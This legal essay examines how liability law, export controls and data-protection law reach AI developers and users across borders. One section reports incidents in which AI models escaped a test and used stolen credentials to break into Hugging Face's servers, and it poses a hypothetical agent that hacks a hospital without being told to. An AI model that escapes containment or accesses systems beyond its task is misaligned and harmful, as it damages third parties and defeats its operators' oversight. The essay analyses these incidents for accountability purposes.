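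Strict product liability avoids some of this argument. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If A were an EU country, the company might therefore escape liability for a model it had published for no commercial purpose, but the exemption would not cover the clinic's paid service.

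### Suing in the company's home courts

The patient can sue in F, where she was hurt, but the engineer and the company may have no property there. Foreign victims therefore often sue a company in its home country, where it has money. Courts there usually base jurisdiction on where the company is incorporated or headquartered, so the patient's nationality seldom matters.

EU courts must generally hear a claim against a company based in their country, even if a court outside the EU would be more convenient. American courts have more freedom to refuse. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), which followed a plane crash in Scotland that killed six people, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of claims against the American makers of the plane and its propellers. The victims were Scottish, the wreckage was in Britain, and a Scottish court could hear the case. The Court gave little weight to the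 fact that Scottish law was less generous to the families. An American AI company could make a similar argument for dismissing a claim by the patient injured in F.

A court in a company's home country can decide a case under another country's law. In 2015 a dam in Brazil collapsed and killed 19 people. The mining company BHP, which half-owned the dam's operator, had a company in England, and hundreds of thousands of Brazilians sued in London. In November 2025 the High Court found BHP liable under Brazilian law, including rules that make polluters strictly liable. It left the amount of compensation to be decided later.

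This arrangement would suit the patient in F. The court in A could order the company to pay from its property in A, but would use F's law to decide what the company owed her. The arrangement would also avoid the main problem of passive personality, since the company would have to meet the standards of the place where its product was used, not those of every user's country of citizenship.

*Cisco* does not rule out such claims in the United States, because it concerned rights to sue for violations of international law, not ordinary tort claims. Indonesian villagers sued ExxonMobil in 2001 over killings and torture by soldiers who guarded its gas operations. Most of their federal claims failed, but their ordinary tort claims survived, and the company settled in 2023, shortly before trial.

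### An agent that nobody told to break in

Suppose the clinic tells an AI agent to clear a backlog of prescriptions. The agent breaks into a hospital's computers in F to get missing records and accidentally changes the patient's prescription. Nobody at the clinic asked it to break in.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a break-in of this kind. According to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), its models escaped from a test and, to get information for a task, used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed their own incidents.

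The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers some computers outside the United States, so a prosecutor might be able to use it for the Medicare break-in in Australia. Intent is the harder problem because prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, as Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, makes the same point about human intent and suggests that Congress may need to act.

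A court cannot solve the problem by treating the agent as the hacker. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) discusses an August appeals court ruling that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under the hacking law. The case concerned a browser agent, made by the AI company Perplexity, that shops on Amazon for its users. A user had at least sent that agent to Amazon, whereas OpenAI's staff had not sent their models to Hugging Face.

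When an agent breaks in unprompted, prosecutors cannot show that anyone intended the access. This distinguishes these incidents from the Morris worm, to which some people compare them. The worm spread through the early internet in 1988 and crashed thousands of computers. A court convicted its author, Robert Morris, under the same hacking law, although he had not meant to do so much damage. The law at the time required him to intend only the access, and he had deliberately released a program designed to enter other people's computers.

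Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the Hugging Face breach would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". American courts can hold a company criminally liable for an employee's crime by attributing the employee's guilty mind to the company. The law does not recognise a state of mind in an AI agent, so there is none to attribute to the company.

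Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that companies can no longer claim ignorance after several such incidents. They do know the risk, but knowing that an agent may someday break into some computer is closer to recklessness than to knowing that it is breaking into a particular one. A legislature that wants to punish that recklessness should create an offence for it. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the hacking law to people who operate AI agents (Mills, 2026, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*).

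An agent's unexpected actions pose fewer problems in civil law. A hospital in F could argue that the clinic was careless to give the agent so much freedom. Since January 2026, a California law has also barred defendants from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case.

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security executive at the software company Ivanti, told the Associated Press that an AI company might be like someone who owns a tiger and fails to lock its cage. But in most American states, a tiger's owner is liable if it escapes and mauls someone even if she locked the cage, because keeping a tiger is so dangerous. If courts treated AI agents the same way, the hospital would not need to prove carelessness.

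American courts may be reluctant to apply this kind of strict liability, which they usually reserve for activities that remain very dangerous even when people take care and that are not in common use. An experimental model being tested for its hacking ability might qualify, but an ordinary office agent probably would not, because so many people use one. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. In a 2024 paper, he argued for strict liability, and for punitive damages when a company risks a disaster too large for it to pay for.

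### The complaint about foreign rivals

Liability in home courts can put a state's own companies at a disadvantage. Suppose A makes its developers strictly liable for injuries anywhere in the world, and G does not. A's developers have to pay for more testing, insurance and lawyers. The clinic in D may then buy a cheaper system from G, and its patients may be no safer.

American companies had a version of this complaint about the Alien Tort Statute. In 2018 the Supreme Court barred claims under it against foreign corporations but left open suits against American ones. After *Cisco*, *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) noted that such suits had been expensive and could drag on for years whatever their merits. An American company that won could still have spent more than a foreign rival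 that couldn't be sued under the statute.

The complaint is weak when a developer knowingly helps a customer commit crimes. The developer can avoid liability by dropping that customer, and it is no defence that someone else would have helped. Whether refusing protects anyone depends partly on how much the customer needs the developer. The Falun Gong plaintiffs alleged that Chinese engineers could not have built the Golden Shield themselves at the time. If they were right, a refusal by Cisco might have made a difference. A security service that can run its surveillance on local models needs a foreign supplier less.

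The complaint is more serious under strict liability, because even a careful developer has to pay. A could reduce the disadvantage by letting its courts apply F's law, as the English court applied Brazilian law to BHP. A's developers and G's developers would then owe the patient the same compensation. A's developers might still be the only ones who paid, but a state has little reason to help its companies avoid debts they owe under the law of the place where they caused harm.

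A rule can also depend on where a product is sold instead of on the company's nationality. Under the EU directive, an importer can be liable for a defective product from outside the EU, so a foreign manufacturer does not gain much by staying abroad. This protects people who use products sold in Europe, but not a patient in F whose clinic bought its system elsewhere. She would be better served if A and G agreed on a common standard, as many states have done for foreign bribery.

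Congress could instead accept the companies' argument and give them immunity, as it did for gunmakers in 2005. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI laboratories were asking for a "liability exemption", which he opposed. According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe. An exemption would undermine that policy for Americans and could leave foreign victims without a remedy in the country where most of the companies' money is.

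## Export controls: restricting people and access by nationality

Export controls require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods or knowledge abroad, whereas liability rules mostly apply after someone has been hurt. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main system for items with both civilian and military uses. Anyone who deliberately breaks its rules can go to prison for up to twenty years.

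Nationality matters in some of these rules and not in others, and people often confuse them.

### The item, the worker and the recipient

Some controls still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. If exporting an American AI chip to China requires a licence, a buyer in Dubai also needs one to resell the chip to China. The foreign direct product rule extends this control to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. A Taiwanese factory may therefore need an American licence to supply a Chinese customer, even if the factory employs no Americans. BIS revised its AI controls in November 2026 but kept the worldwide version of this rule for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also removed AI model weights from its control list.

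Other controls apply to a US person's own work. An American engineer may need a licence to help a foreign weapons programme even if every part and tool is foreign.

Some export controls depend on the recipient's nationality. Under the deemed-export rule, a laboratory in Boston needs the same licence to give controlled source code to an Iranian researcher in Boston as it would to send the code to Iran.

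| What the control follows | Who needs the licence | Ground of jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| The item | Whoever ships it, of any nationality | Territory if it leaves the United States; disputed if it was made abroad |
| A US person's work | The US person | Active personality, or territory for foreigners in the United States |
| The recipient's nationality | The supplier | Usually territory, because the supplier is in the United States |

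Only the controls on a US person's work depend on active personality. In the Boston example, the researcher's nationality determines whether the laboratory needs a licence, but the duty falls on the laboratory, which is in the United States. The licence requirement isn't based on passive personality either, because the researcher is not a victim. The foreign direct product rule is harder to classify because a chip has no nationality in international law. The United States has to justify the rule in some other way, perhaps under the protective principle.

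### What counts as "support"

The main American rule on US persons' work is section 744.6 of the Export Administration Regulations. It defines "US person" much as the outbound-investment rules do, and both definitions include anyone physically in the United States, but section 744.6 also includes some refugees.

The US rule *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* (eCFR) forbids US persons to "support" certain activities without a licence. These include work on nuclear explosives and missiles in some countries, and on chemical or biological weapons anywhere. In its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021), the Bureau of Industry and Security added military intelligence, using powers that Congress had granted in 2018. That part of the rule applies to China, Russia, Venezuela and several other countries.

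"Support" covers shipping foreign goods from one foreign country to another and "performing any contract, service, or employment" that a person knows may help the weapons project or intelligence body. The regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge.

This wording already covers some AI work. Suppose the engineer in the worked case were American and took a second job in C, adapting a model for Chinese military intelligence. She would need a licence even though the model, the computers and the customer were all foreign, and BIS would normally refuse to grant one. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that US persons might need a licence to help train AI models for Chinese companies if they knew the models were meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

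Prosecutors could act before anyone was harmed and without proving what the finished model did, but they would have to prove that the engineer knew the purpose of the work. The rule also would not cover her badly tested medical system, because careless testing does not count as support for a weapon or a spy agency.

### Americans at Chinese chip companies

On 7 October 2022 BIS applied section 744.6 to China's chip industry. It informed all US persons that helping Chinese factories to make advanced chips "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction. They now needed a licence to ship equipment to those factories, arrange such shipments or service the equipment, even if it had no American content.

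The Wall Street Journal soon counted at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 publicly listed Chinese chip companies. The count covers executives the rule might affect and doesn't show how many resigned. It also leaves out junior engineers and permanent residents. ASML, a Dutch company that makes chip-manufacturing machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rule. American equipment makers withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory, a Chinese producer of memory chips.

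The rule restricted particular tasks but never forbade Americans to work for Chinese chip companies. BIS soon explained that the restricted tasks did not include clerical work, and a year later it wrote that guidance into the regulations. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, described the revision as "refining and better focusing" the restrictions. A US person now needs a licence if she authorises a restricted shipment, delivers it or services the equipment, but not if she only prepares the invoices.

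That still left the head of a Chinese equipment maker in a difficult position, since the job routinely includes approving sales to Chinese factories. Gerald Yin founded AMEC, one of these companies, in Shanghai after about twenty years in Silicon Valley. He was an American citizen when the rule took effect, but AMEC's annual report in 2025 listed him as Chinese. Whatever his reasons, section 744.6 does not apply to work a former citizen does abroad after giving up American nationality, unless he is still a US person on other grounds.

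In August 2026, according to eCFR, the rule covered factories whose owners are headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS reviews most licence applications with a presumption of refusal. But the chip restrictions no longer apply to individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or listed friendly countries, unless the company has a majority owner based in an embargoed country. An American engineer at ASML can therefore service a machine without the licence she would need to service it for a Chinese employer. If she freelances, whether she needs a licence can depend on the client.

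The exemption was sensible. In 2022 the rule barred an ASML engineer from a repair because of her passport, although a Dutch colleague could do it. BIS now considers the employer as well as the worker, which fits di Martino's argument that citizenship is a poor substitute for a real connection.

### Hacking for the Emirates

Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke had worked for American intelligence agencies or the military. They later worked in the United Arab Emirates for an American contractor that had the US government's permission to provide certain services there. In 2016 they moved to an Emirati company, where they managed hacking operations for the Emirati government. Their new team built tools that could break into a phone without its owner clicking on anything.

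The State Department's arms-export rules require US persons to get a licence before providing a "defense service" to foreigners. The men did not get one, despite repeated warnings that they needed one. In September 2021 the Justice Department announced that they would pay a total of $1.685 million to avoid a trial. They also had to give up any future American security clearance and accept limits on the work they could do.

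This is probably the closest precedent for AI specialists who take dangerous skills to a foreign government. But the operations also reached computers in the United States, and the men faced hacking charges as well, so it isn't a pure case of active personality. Because they settled, no court decided how broadly to define a defence service. An AI engineer who builds a general surveillance system could argue that she provided ordinary software.

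Section 744.6 might not catch her either. Its intelligence provision covers only military intelligence in named countries, and the Emirates are not one of them. Congress later allowed the Bureau of Industry and Security to control US persons' work for foreign "military, security, or intelligence services" more broadly, and the agency proposed to use that power in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls* (2024). As of August 2026, section 744.6 still did not include the expansion. An American who helped a foreign secret police force find dissidents could therefore escape liability, especially after the Supreme Court's *Cisco* ruling closed off many lawsuits by victims.

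### Americans on investment committees

The Treasury's outbound-investment rules similarly bar US persons from some investments in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology, and require them to report others.

Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* describes a duty that applies to the individual more directly than the duty to restrain foreign companies she controls. A US person may not "knowingly direct" a foreign company to make an investment that would be illegal for her to make herself. For example, an American partner in a Singapore fund could break the rules by leading its investment in a Chinese military AI company, even if all the money came from Singapore. The current rules let her stay out of the decision while her colleagues go ahead, so the Chinese company loses her judgement and contacts but may still get the money.

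In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. The Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue new regulations, and the existing ones remain in force until then, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). The Act covers more countries and, according to Pillsbury, adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems.

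The Act's effect on individual Americans is mixed. According to Sidley's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025* (2026), a US person who directs a foreigner's deal that is reportable but not prohibited must notify the Treasury. But the duty not to direct prohibited deals will no longer cover limited-partner investments in foreign funds, in which the investor normally supplies money without managing it.

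### Eighteen days of the Fable order

The rules on US persons govern what Americans do for foreigners, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to control who could use an American AI system.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its two most capable models. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The government was concerned that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the weakness it had seen was narrow and did not justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

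Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The department often sends such letters privately to stop chip sales to specific Chinese buyers. The method was familiar, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this order unprecedented. The order applied equally to citizens of friendly countries and citizens of China.

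The restriction did not depend on nationality alone, because the regulations exclude permanent residents from the definition of "foreign person." A Canadian employee in San Francisco could keep using the models with a green card but not with a temporary work visa.

Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone that day, including Americans, to whom the order did not apply. The restriction on staff could also have made the underlying problem harder to fix. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that it might shut out some of the researchers whose help the company needed.

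On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not extend this exemption to Fable 5. Commerce removed the restrictions on both models on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them.

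### Whether Anthropic had exported anything

Lifting the order did not settle whether it had been lawful. The main dispute is over the case where someone in Toronto types a question into a model running on a server in the United States. The user receives an answer, but the model's weights never leave the server.

Sending the weights to Toronto would be much easier to describe as an export, since anyone who has them can run the model. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls. But a control on weights would affect only people with access to them, such as some of Anthropic's engineers, not ordinary users.

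To restrict access by foreigners inside the United States, Commerce needed the deemed-export rule, which applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares Fable with ordinary software. The rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs but people cannot easily read. A person who installs a program at least has a copy of its object code, whereas a Fable user has only the answers.

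Commerce could reply that the answers are enough to copy the model. In distillation, a rival laboratory asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own system on the replies. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. According to the essay in Harvard Law Review, a skilled programmer can also work backwards from object code to source code, yet the regulations exclude object code. The essay's reading of the current rule is the better one, because giving a customer answers from which she might extract a secret is different from giving her the secret. Distillation may still be a good reason to change the rule.

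BIS's past advice also favours Anthropic. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the agency said that providing remote access to computing power or software is not an export if the customer receives no controlled code or technology. Companies have relied on that advice to build cloud businesses, and Mayer Brown observes that the opinions were still on the agency's website when Lutnick sent his letter. BIS can change its position, but a private letter to one company is an awkward way to do so.

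Commerce might have had a better case if it had focused on particular answers. The regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein suggests that this could cover some of a model's output. Instructions for making a controlled cyber weapon might qualify, but the letter also blocked output that would not, such as a summary of a rental contract. It did not identify any controlled item that the models would help people make.

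The provisions that Commerce cited also caused difficulty. One, section 744.22, deals with military intelligence in a limited group of countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that public reports gave the government some reason to worry about foreign military intelligence. But the firm knew of no precedent for using this provision to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

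The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It has no list of countries, so it is a more natural basis for a worldwide order. But it is still part of a law about exports and transfers, so the question remains whether Anthropic had exported or transferred anything. Under the existing rules, Commerce had a reasonable case for restricting foreign staff who handled the weights and a weak one for cutting off ordinary users.

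### A law firm's supplier goes to court

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and relied on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in Washington, asking the court to cancel the order and calling the harm to its business "existential" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*).

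Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers by treating access to a model as an export. It also argued that the models and their answers might be "informational materials", which Congress protects under a separate economic sanctions law. The export argument is stronger because Commerce had not relied on the sanctions law, so that law's protection may not apply.

No court is known to have ruled on the merits of *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. The government lifted the order a week after the company sued, which removed the most urgent reason for an injunction. Courts often dismiss such a case as moot, though a plaintiff can sometimes continue if the government is likely to do the same thing again.

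Congress could settle the issue for the future. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let Commerce control a foreign person's remote use of an item if the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It was still pending at the end of June. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) acknowledged that existing law "does not explicitly address" remote access, which is some evidence, though not proof, that Commerce lacked the power to control it.

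The bill's definition covers a foreign person who connects from anywhere other than the item's physical location, including from elsewhere in the United States. If Commerce controlled a model running in Oregon, a Canadian student in Chicago could need permission under the bill to use it, but her American roommate would not. Commerce would still have to show that the model was an item subject to its control, because the bill does not define models as such items.

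### Sorting by headquarters

Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. But a Chinese company could rent time on the same chips from a data centre in Malaysia. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule meant to close that gap, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*.

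The rule took effect on 19 November. Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already provided such services have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial systems that recommend products or posts.

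This combines an item control with a recipient control. The United States claims jurisdiction over the chip even when it is in Malaysia, and the location of the renter's headquarters determines whether the data centre needs a licence. The individual user's nationality does not matter, so a French engineer working for a Chinese AI company can trigger the licence requirement, while a Chinese citizen working for a French bank does not.

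*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule narrows the old cloud opinions without fully overturning them. The rule is easier to defend legally than the Fable order because BIS controls the chips and does not have to argue that every session on a computer is an export.

### Checking passports at scale

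An AI company can usually estimate a user's location from her internet connection, although she can disguise it. Her nationality is harder to determine, because a German on holiday in Chicago looks much like an American. A company account does not reveal its users' nationalities either. Legion is an American customer, but an order aimed at foreign persons still covered its developers in Canada.

Anthropic could have asked users for identity documents, but it could not have done this for hundreds of millions of people on a Friday evening. A passport would not always have been enough. An Indian passport, for example, does not show whether its holder is also a US permanent resident, so the company would have had to check immigration documents. It would also have had to keep its records up to date, because permanent residents can lose that status.

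With more notice, companies could probably build such a system. Banks already check customers' identities, and employers check workers' right to work. Soon after the shutdown, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, to consider whether they needed controls to assess users' nationality. But people who use a chatbot for medical or legal questions may not want to give it their passport, and some people have no suitable documents.

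The exemption of 26 June avoided much of this work by approving organisations and their foreign employees together. The November chip rule also focuses on organisations. A data centre has far fewer large customers than a chatbot has users, and it can investigate who owns each customer. This is still not easy, because a Chinese company can rent through a shell company or a reseller. But if the data centre makes a mistake about one customer, it does not have to cut off the others.

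A company that tried to avoid passive personality jurisdiction by turning away one country's citizens would face the same difficulty. A state can reduce this difficulty by applying its rules to services offered in its own market. If it insists on basing them on nationality, it should expect companies either to collect everyone's documents or to do what Anthropic did and cut off the state's own citizens too.

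## Data protection: protecting people by location and market

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, limits what organisations may do with information about identifiable people, including the photos, messages and medical records that developers use to train AI. It applies to companies all over the world and is probably the best-known technology law with effects abroad. It protects people in Europe and anyone elsewhere whose data a European business handles, whatever their nationality, so the common description of it as protecting Europeans is inaccurate.

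### Establishment, offering and monitoring

Article 3 of the GDPR sets out three grounds on which the regulation applies. The first covers any organisation that processes personal data "in the context of the activities of an establishment" in the Union, even if the computers are elsewhere. Processing means almost anything done with data, including storing it.

Whether a company has an establishment in the EU depends on its presence there, not its nationality. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR* (2019), which the EU's national regulators agreed together, give the example of a Chinese online shop that handles all its data in China but has a marketing office in Berlin. Because of that office, the GDPR covers the shop's European sales. A single employee can count as an establishment if the arrangement is stable, but a website does not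 count merely because people in the EU can open it.

The other two links apply to organisations with no establishment in the Union. The law covers such an organisation if it processes data about people "who are in the Union" and the processing relates either to offering those people goods or services, paid or free, or to monitoring what they do there. The offer has to be deliberate, and prices in euros or advertisements aimed at Germans would be evidence of that.

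The regulation's preamble extends this protection to people "whatever their nationality or place of residence". In international law terms, the grounds for jurisdiction are territory and effects.

### A Portuguese woman in São Paulo and a Brazilian in Paris

Suppose a Portuguese citizen lives in São Paulo and asks a Brazilian company's chatbot about her health. The GDPR does not apply because the company serves only Brazil. The European Data Protection Board reaches the same conclusion about a Taiwanese bank whose customers include German citizens. The woman in São Paulo has to rely on Brazil's data protection law, which protects people in Brazil on similar principles. The same is true if she keeps using the chatbot on a trip to Lisbon, because the company is still serving its Brazilian market.

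If she switches to a chatbot run by a company in Lyon, the GDPR does cover her, and it covers her Brazilian neighbour equally, because the company has an establishment in France.

If a Brazilian tourist in Paris downloads an American city guide that operates there and tracks his location to show him restaurant advertisements, the GDPR protects him under both the offering and the monitoring tests. It does not protect him when he reads the news on an app aimed only at Brazil. His protection depends on which market each company is targeting, even though he is in the same place when he uses both apps. A company can know its target market more easily than a user's citizenship, but the tourist may not know which market an app is aimed at.

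The same would be true of the patient in the worked case, a citizen of E who was hurt in F. If E were Portugal and F were Brazil, her citizenship would not entitle her to protection under the GDPR. If F were Portugal and the clinic offered its service there, the regulation would protect all the clinic's patients in F. The GDPR also does not apply to work done abroad just because a European does it. If B were Portugal, the engineer's Portuguese citizenship would not bring her work in C under the regulation.

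### The AI Act's output test

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also bases its scope on the market. Article 2 covers deployers in the Union and anyone, wherever they are based, who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market. It extends to foreign deployers and providers (roughly, developers who market a system under their own name) when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

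Without the output test, a Dutch employer could send job applications to a contractor outside the EU, have the contractor rank the candidates with an AI system, and use the ranking in Rotterdam, all without the contractor having to follow the Act.

The rule is less clear when output reaches the Union by accident. The preamble refers to output *intended* for use in the Union, but Article 2 does not mention intention. Suppose the ranking was made for an employer in Nairobi, who later forwarded it to a Belgian subsidiary. The contractor may be covered under the article's wording but not under the preamble's. The narrower reading seems better, because otherwise a customer could bring a developer under EU law without the developer knowing.

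The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and according to its preamble this applies wherever the training took place. Shemtov (2026), in *Against Extraterritorial Reach*, argues that using market access to extend copyright standards abroad has an uncertain legal basis, and advises Britain not to adopt this approach. The EU can answer that providers don't have to sell there. That answer is stronger for rules about a model's behaviour, which reaches European users, than for rules about copying done entirely in a country that allows it.

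### A clause about citizens in China's law

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, starts out much like the GDPR. Article 3 covers the handling of personal information in China, as well as handling abroad if the purpose is to provide products or services to people in China or to analyse their behaviour. So the law protects a Brazilian in Shanghai, but generally not a Chinese student using a French app in Paris.

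Under Article 42, by contrast, the national internet regulator can blacklist a foreign organisation that handles data in a way that harms the rights of Chinese *citizens*, or China's security or public interest, and forbid others to supply it with personal information. The article does not require the citizens to be in China. On its wording, the regulator could therefore blacklist the French app for what it did to the student in Paris, which would be passive personality jurisdiction.

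The penalty is well chosen, because the regulator can enforce it at home by stopping data from leaving China. It would matter mainly to app developers who want Chinese users or suppliers.

### The American bulk-data rule

The US Justice Department's bulk-data rule, most of which took effect in April 2025, imposes duties by nationality. It mainly restricts what US persons may do, in order to keep large collections of sensitive data about Americans away from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It defines "US person" much as the outbound-investment rules do, so it binds an American who sells data from an office in Paris but generally not a French competitor there.

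US persons may not sell such data to those countries or to people and companies linked to them. They must meet security requirements to take on staff, suppliers or investors with those links. The rule applies above certain thresholds, including 100 people for genetic data, 1,000 for faceprints and other biometric data, and 10,000 for health records.

In one of the rule's examples, an American subsidiary of a company in a listed country trains a chatbot on Americans' health records, and the chatbot can reproduce those records if someone prompts it in the right way. Licensing the chatbot to the parent company counts as selling the data if the subsidiary knew or should have known that the chatbot could reproduce the records.

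Nationality also affects whose data the rule protects, because the data must be about US persons. But the rule identifies forbidden recipients mostly by where they live, who owns them and whom they work for. As with the chip rule of November 2026, Chinese nationality alone does not trigger the restrictions.

The bulk-data rule differs from the GDPR because it has a different purpose. The GDPR gives rights to individuals, so its drafters had to define whose rights it protects. The bulk-data rule protects the American state against foreign intelligence services and gives no rights to the people in the database, so its drafters could begin with the sellers whom American prosecutors can most easily punish.

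### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, incorporated in Delaware, copies pictures of faces from public websites. Its software turns each face into a list of numbers stored in a database, and the company sells searches of that database to police and security agencies. An officer uploads a photo and receives similar faces, with links to the pages they came from. According to the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), the database held more than 20 billion images in October 2022 and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day. CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* gives the company's later figure of over 60 billion.

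Many of those faces belong to people in Europe, who never consented. In 2021 privacy groups complained to regulators in five countries, according to Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law*. Five authorities have since fined Clearview.

| Country | Date | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.55 million (about €9 million) |
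| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million for not complying |

The fines total a little over €100 million, close to the figure in Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint from Austrian NGO over EU data collection*. Clearview is not known to have paid any of it. CyberInsider reported that the company had contested the British fine, ignored the others, and continued processing Europeans' data. When the Dutch fine was announced, Clearview's chief legal officer called it unenforceable, pointing out that the company had no offices or customers in the EU.

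### The British courts

Britain kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so its regulator, the Information Commissioner, relied on much the same rules. Clearview had no office in Britain. British organisations made 721 searches while trying the service between June 2019 and March 2020, but by the time of the fine Clearview's customers were in the United States and countries such as Brazil, Mexico and Panama.

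The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the regulator, ruled for Clearview in October 2023. It accepted that police used the service to monitor people, for example by working out where a suspect would be, and that Clearview's work was related to that monitoring. But it decided that the processing fell outside the regulation because the customers were foreign police and security agencies, so the Commissioner had no jurisdiction.

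The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. Clearview had argued that regulating it would indirectly regulate foreign governments, contrary to comity, the respect that states owe one another. The judges replied that a private company does not share a state's immunity when it sells a service on its own account and is neither the state's servant nor its agent. They also read "monitoring" broadly, so that automatically collecting and sorting data for possible later use can count, even if no human is watching and someone else does the analysis.

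Clearview's lawyers also relied on the presumption that Parliament does not legislate for foreigners abroad, which British courts usually apply, partly because such laws tend to be futile. The judges did not dispute the presumption in general, but it did not apply here because the GDPR expressly covers organisations abroad.

The ruling settled only jurisdiction, and the judges sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law. Before that could happen, Clearview obtained permission to appeal (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case over three days from 19 October 2026. Privacy International argues that if Clearview itself monitors behaviour, the appeal must fail regardless of who its customers are (Rijo, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, 2026). Clearview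 denies monitoring behaviour and argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, 2026).

No judgment has been reported yet. Even if the Commissioner wins, the lower tribunal still has to consider the fine itself, more than four years after it was imposed.

### Going after the managers

When the Dutch regulator announced its fine, its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would examine whether it could also fine Clearview's directors personally. He argued that directors are liable if they know the company is breaking the GDPR, have the power to stop it and choose not to. The regulator does not appear to have fined any of them, and such a fine would be hard to collect from a director who kept her money in the United States.

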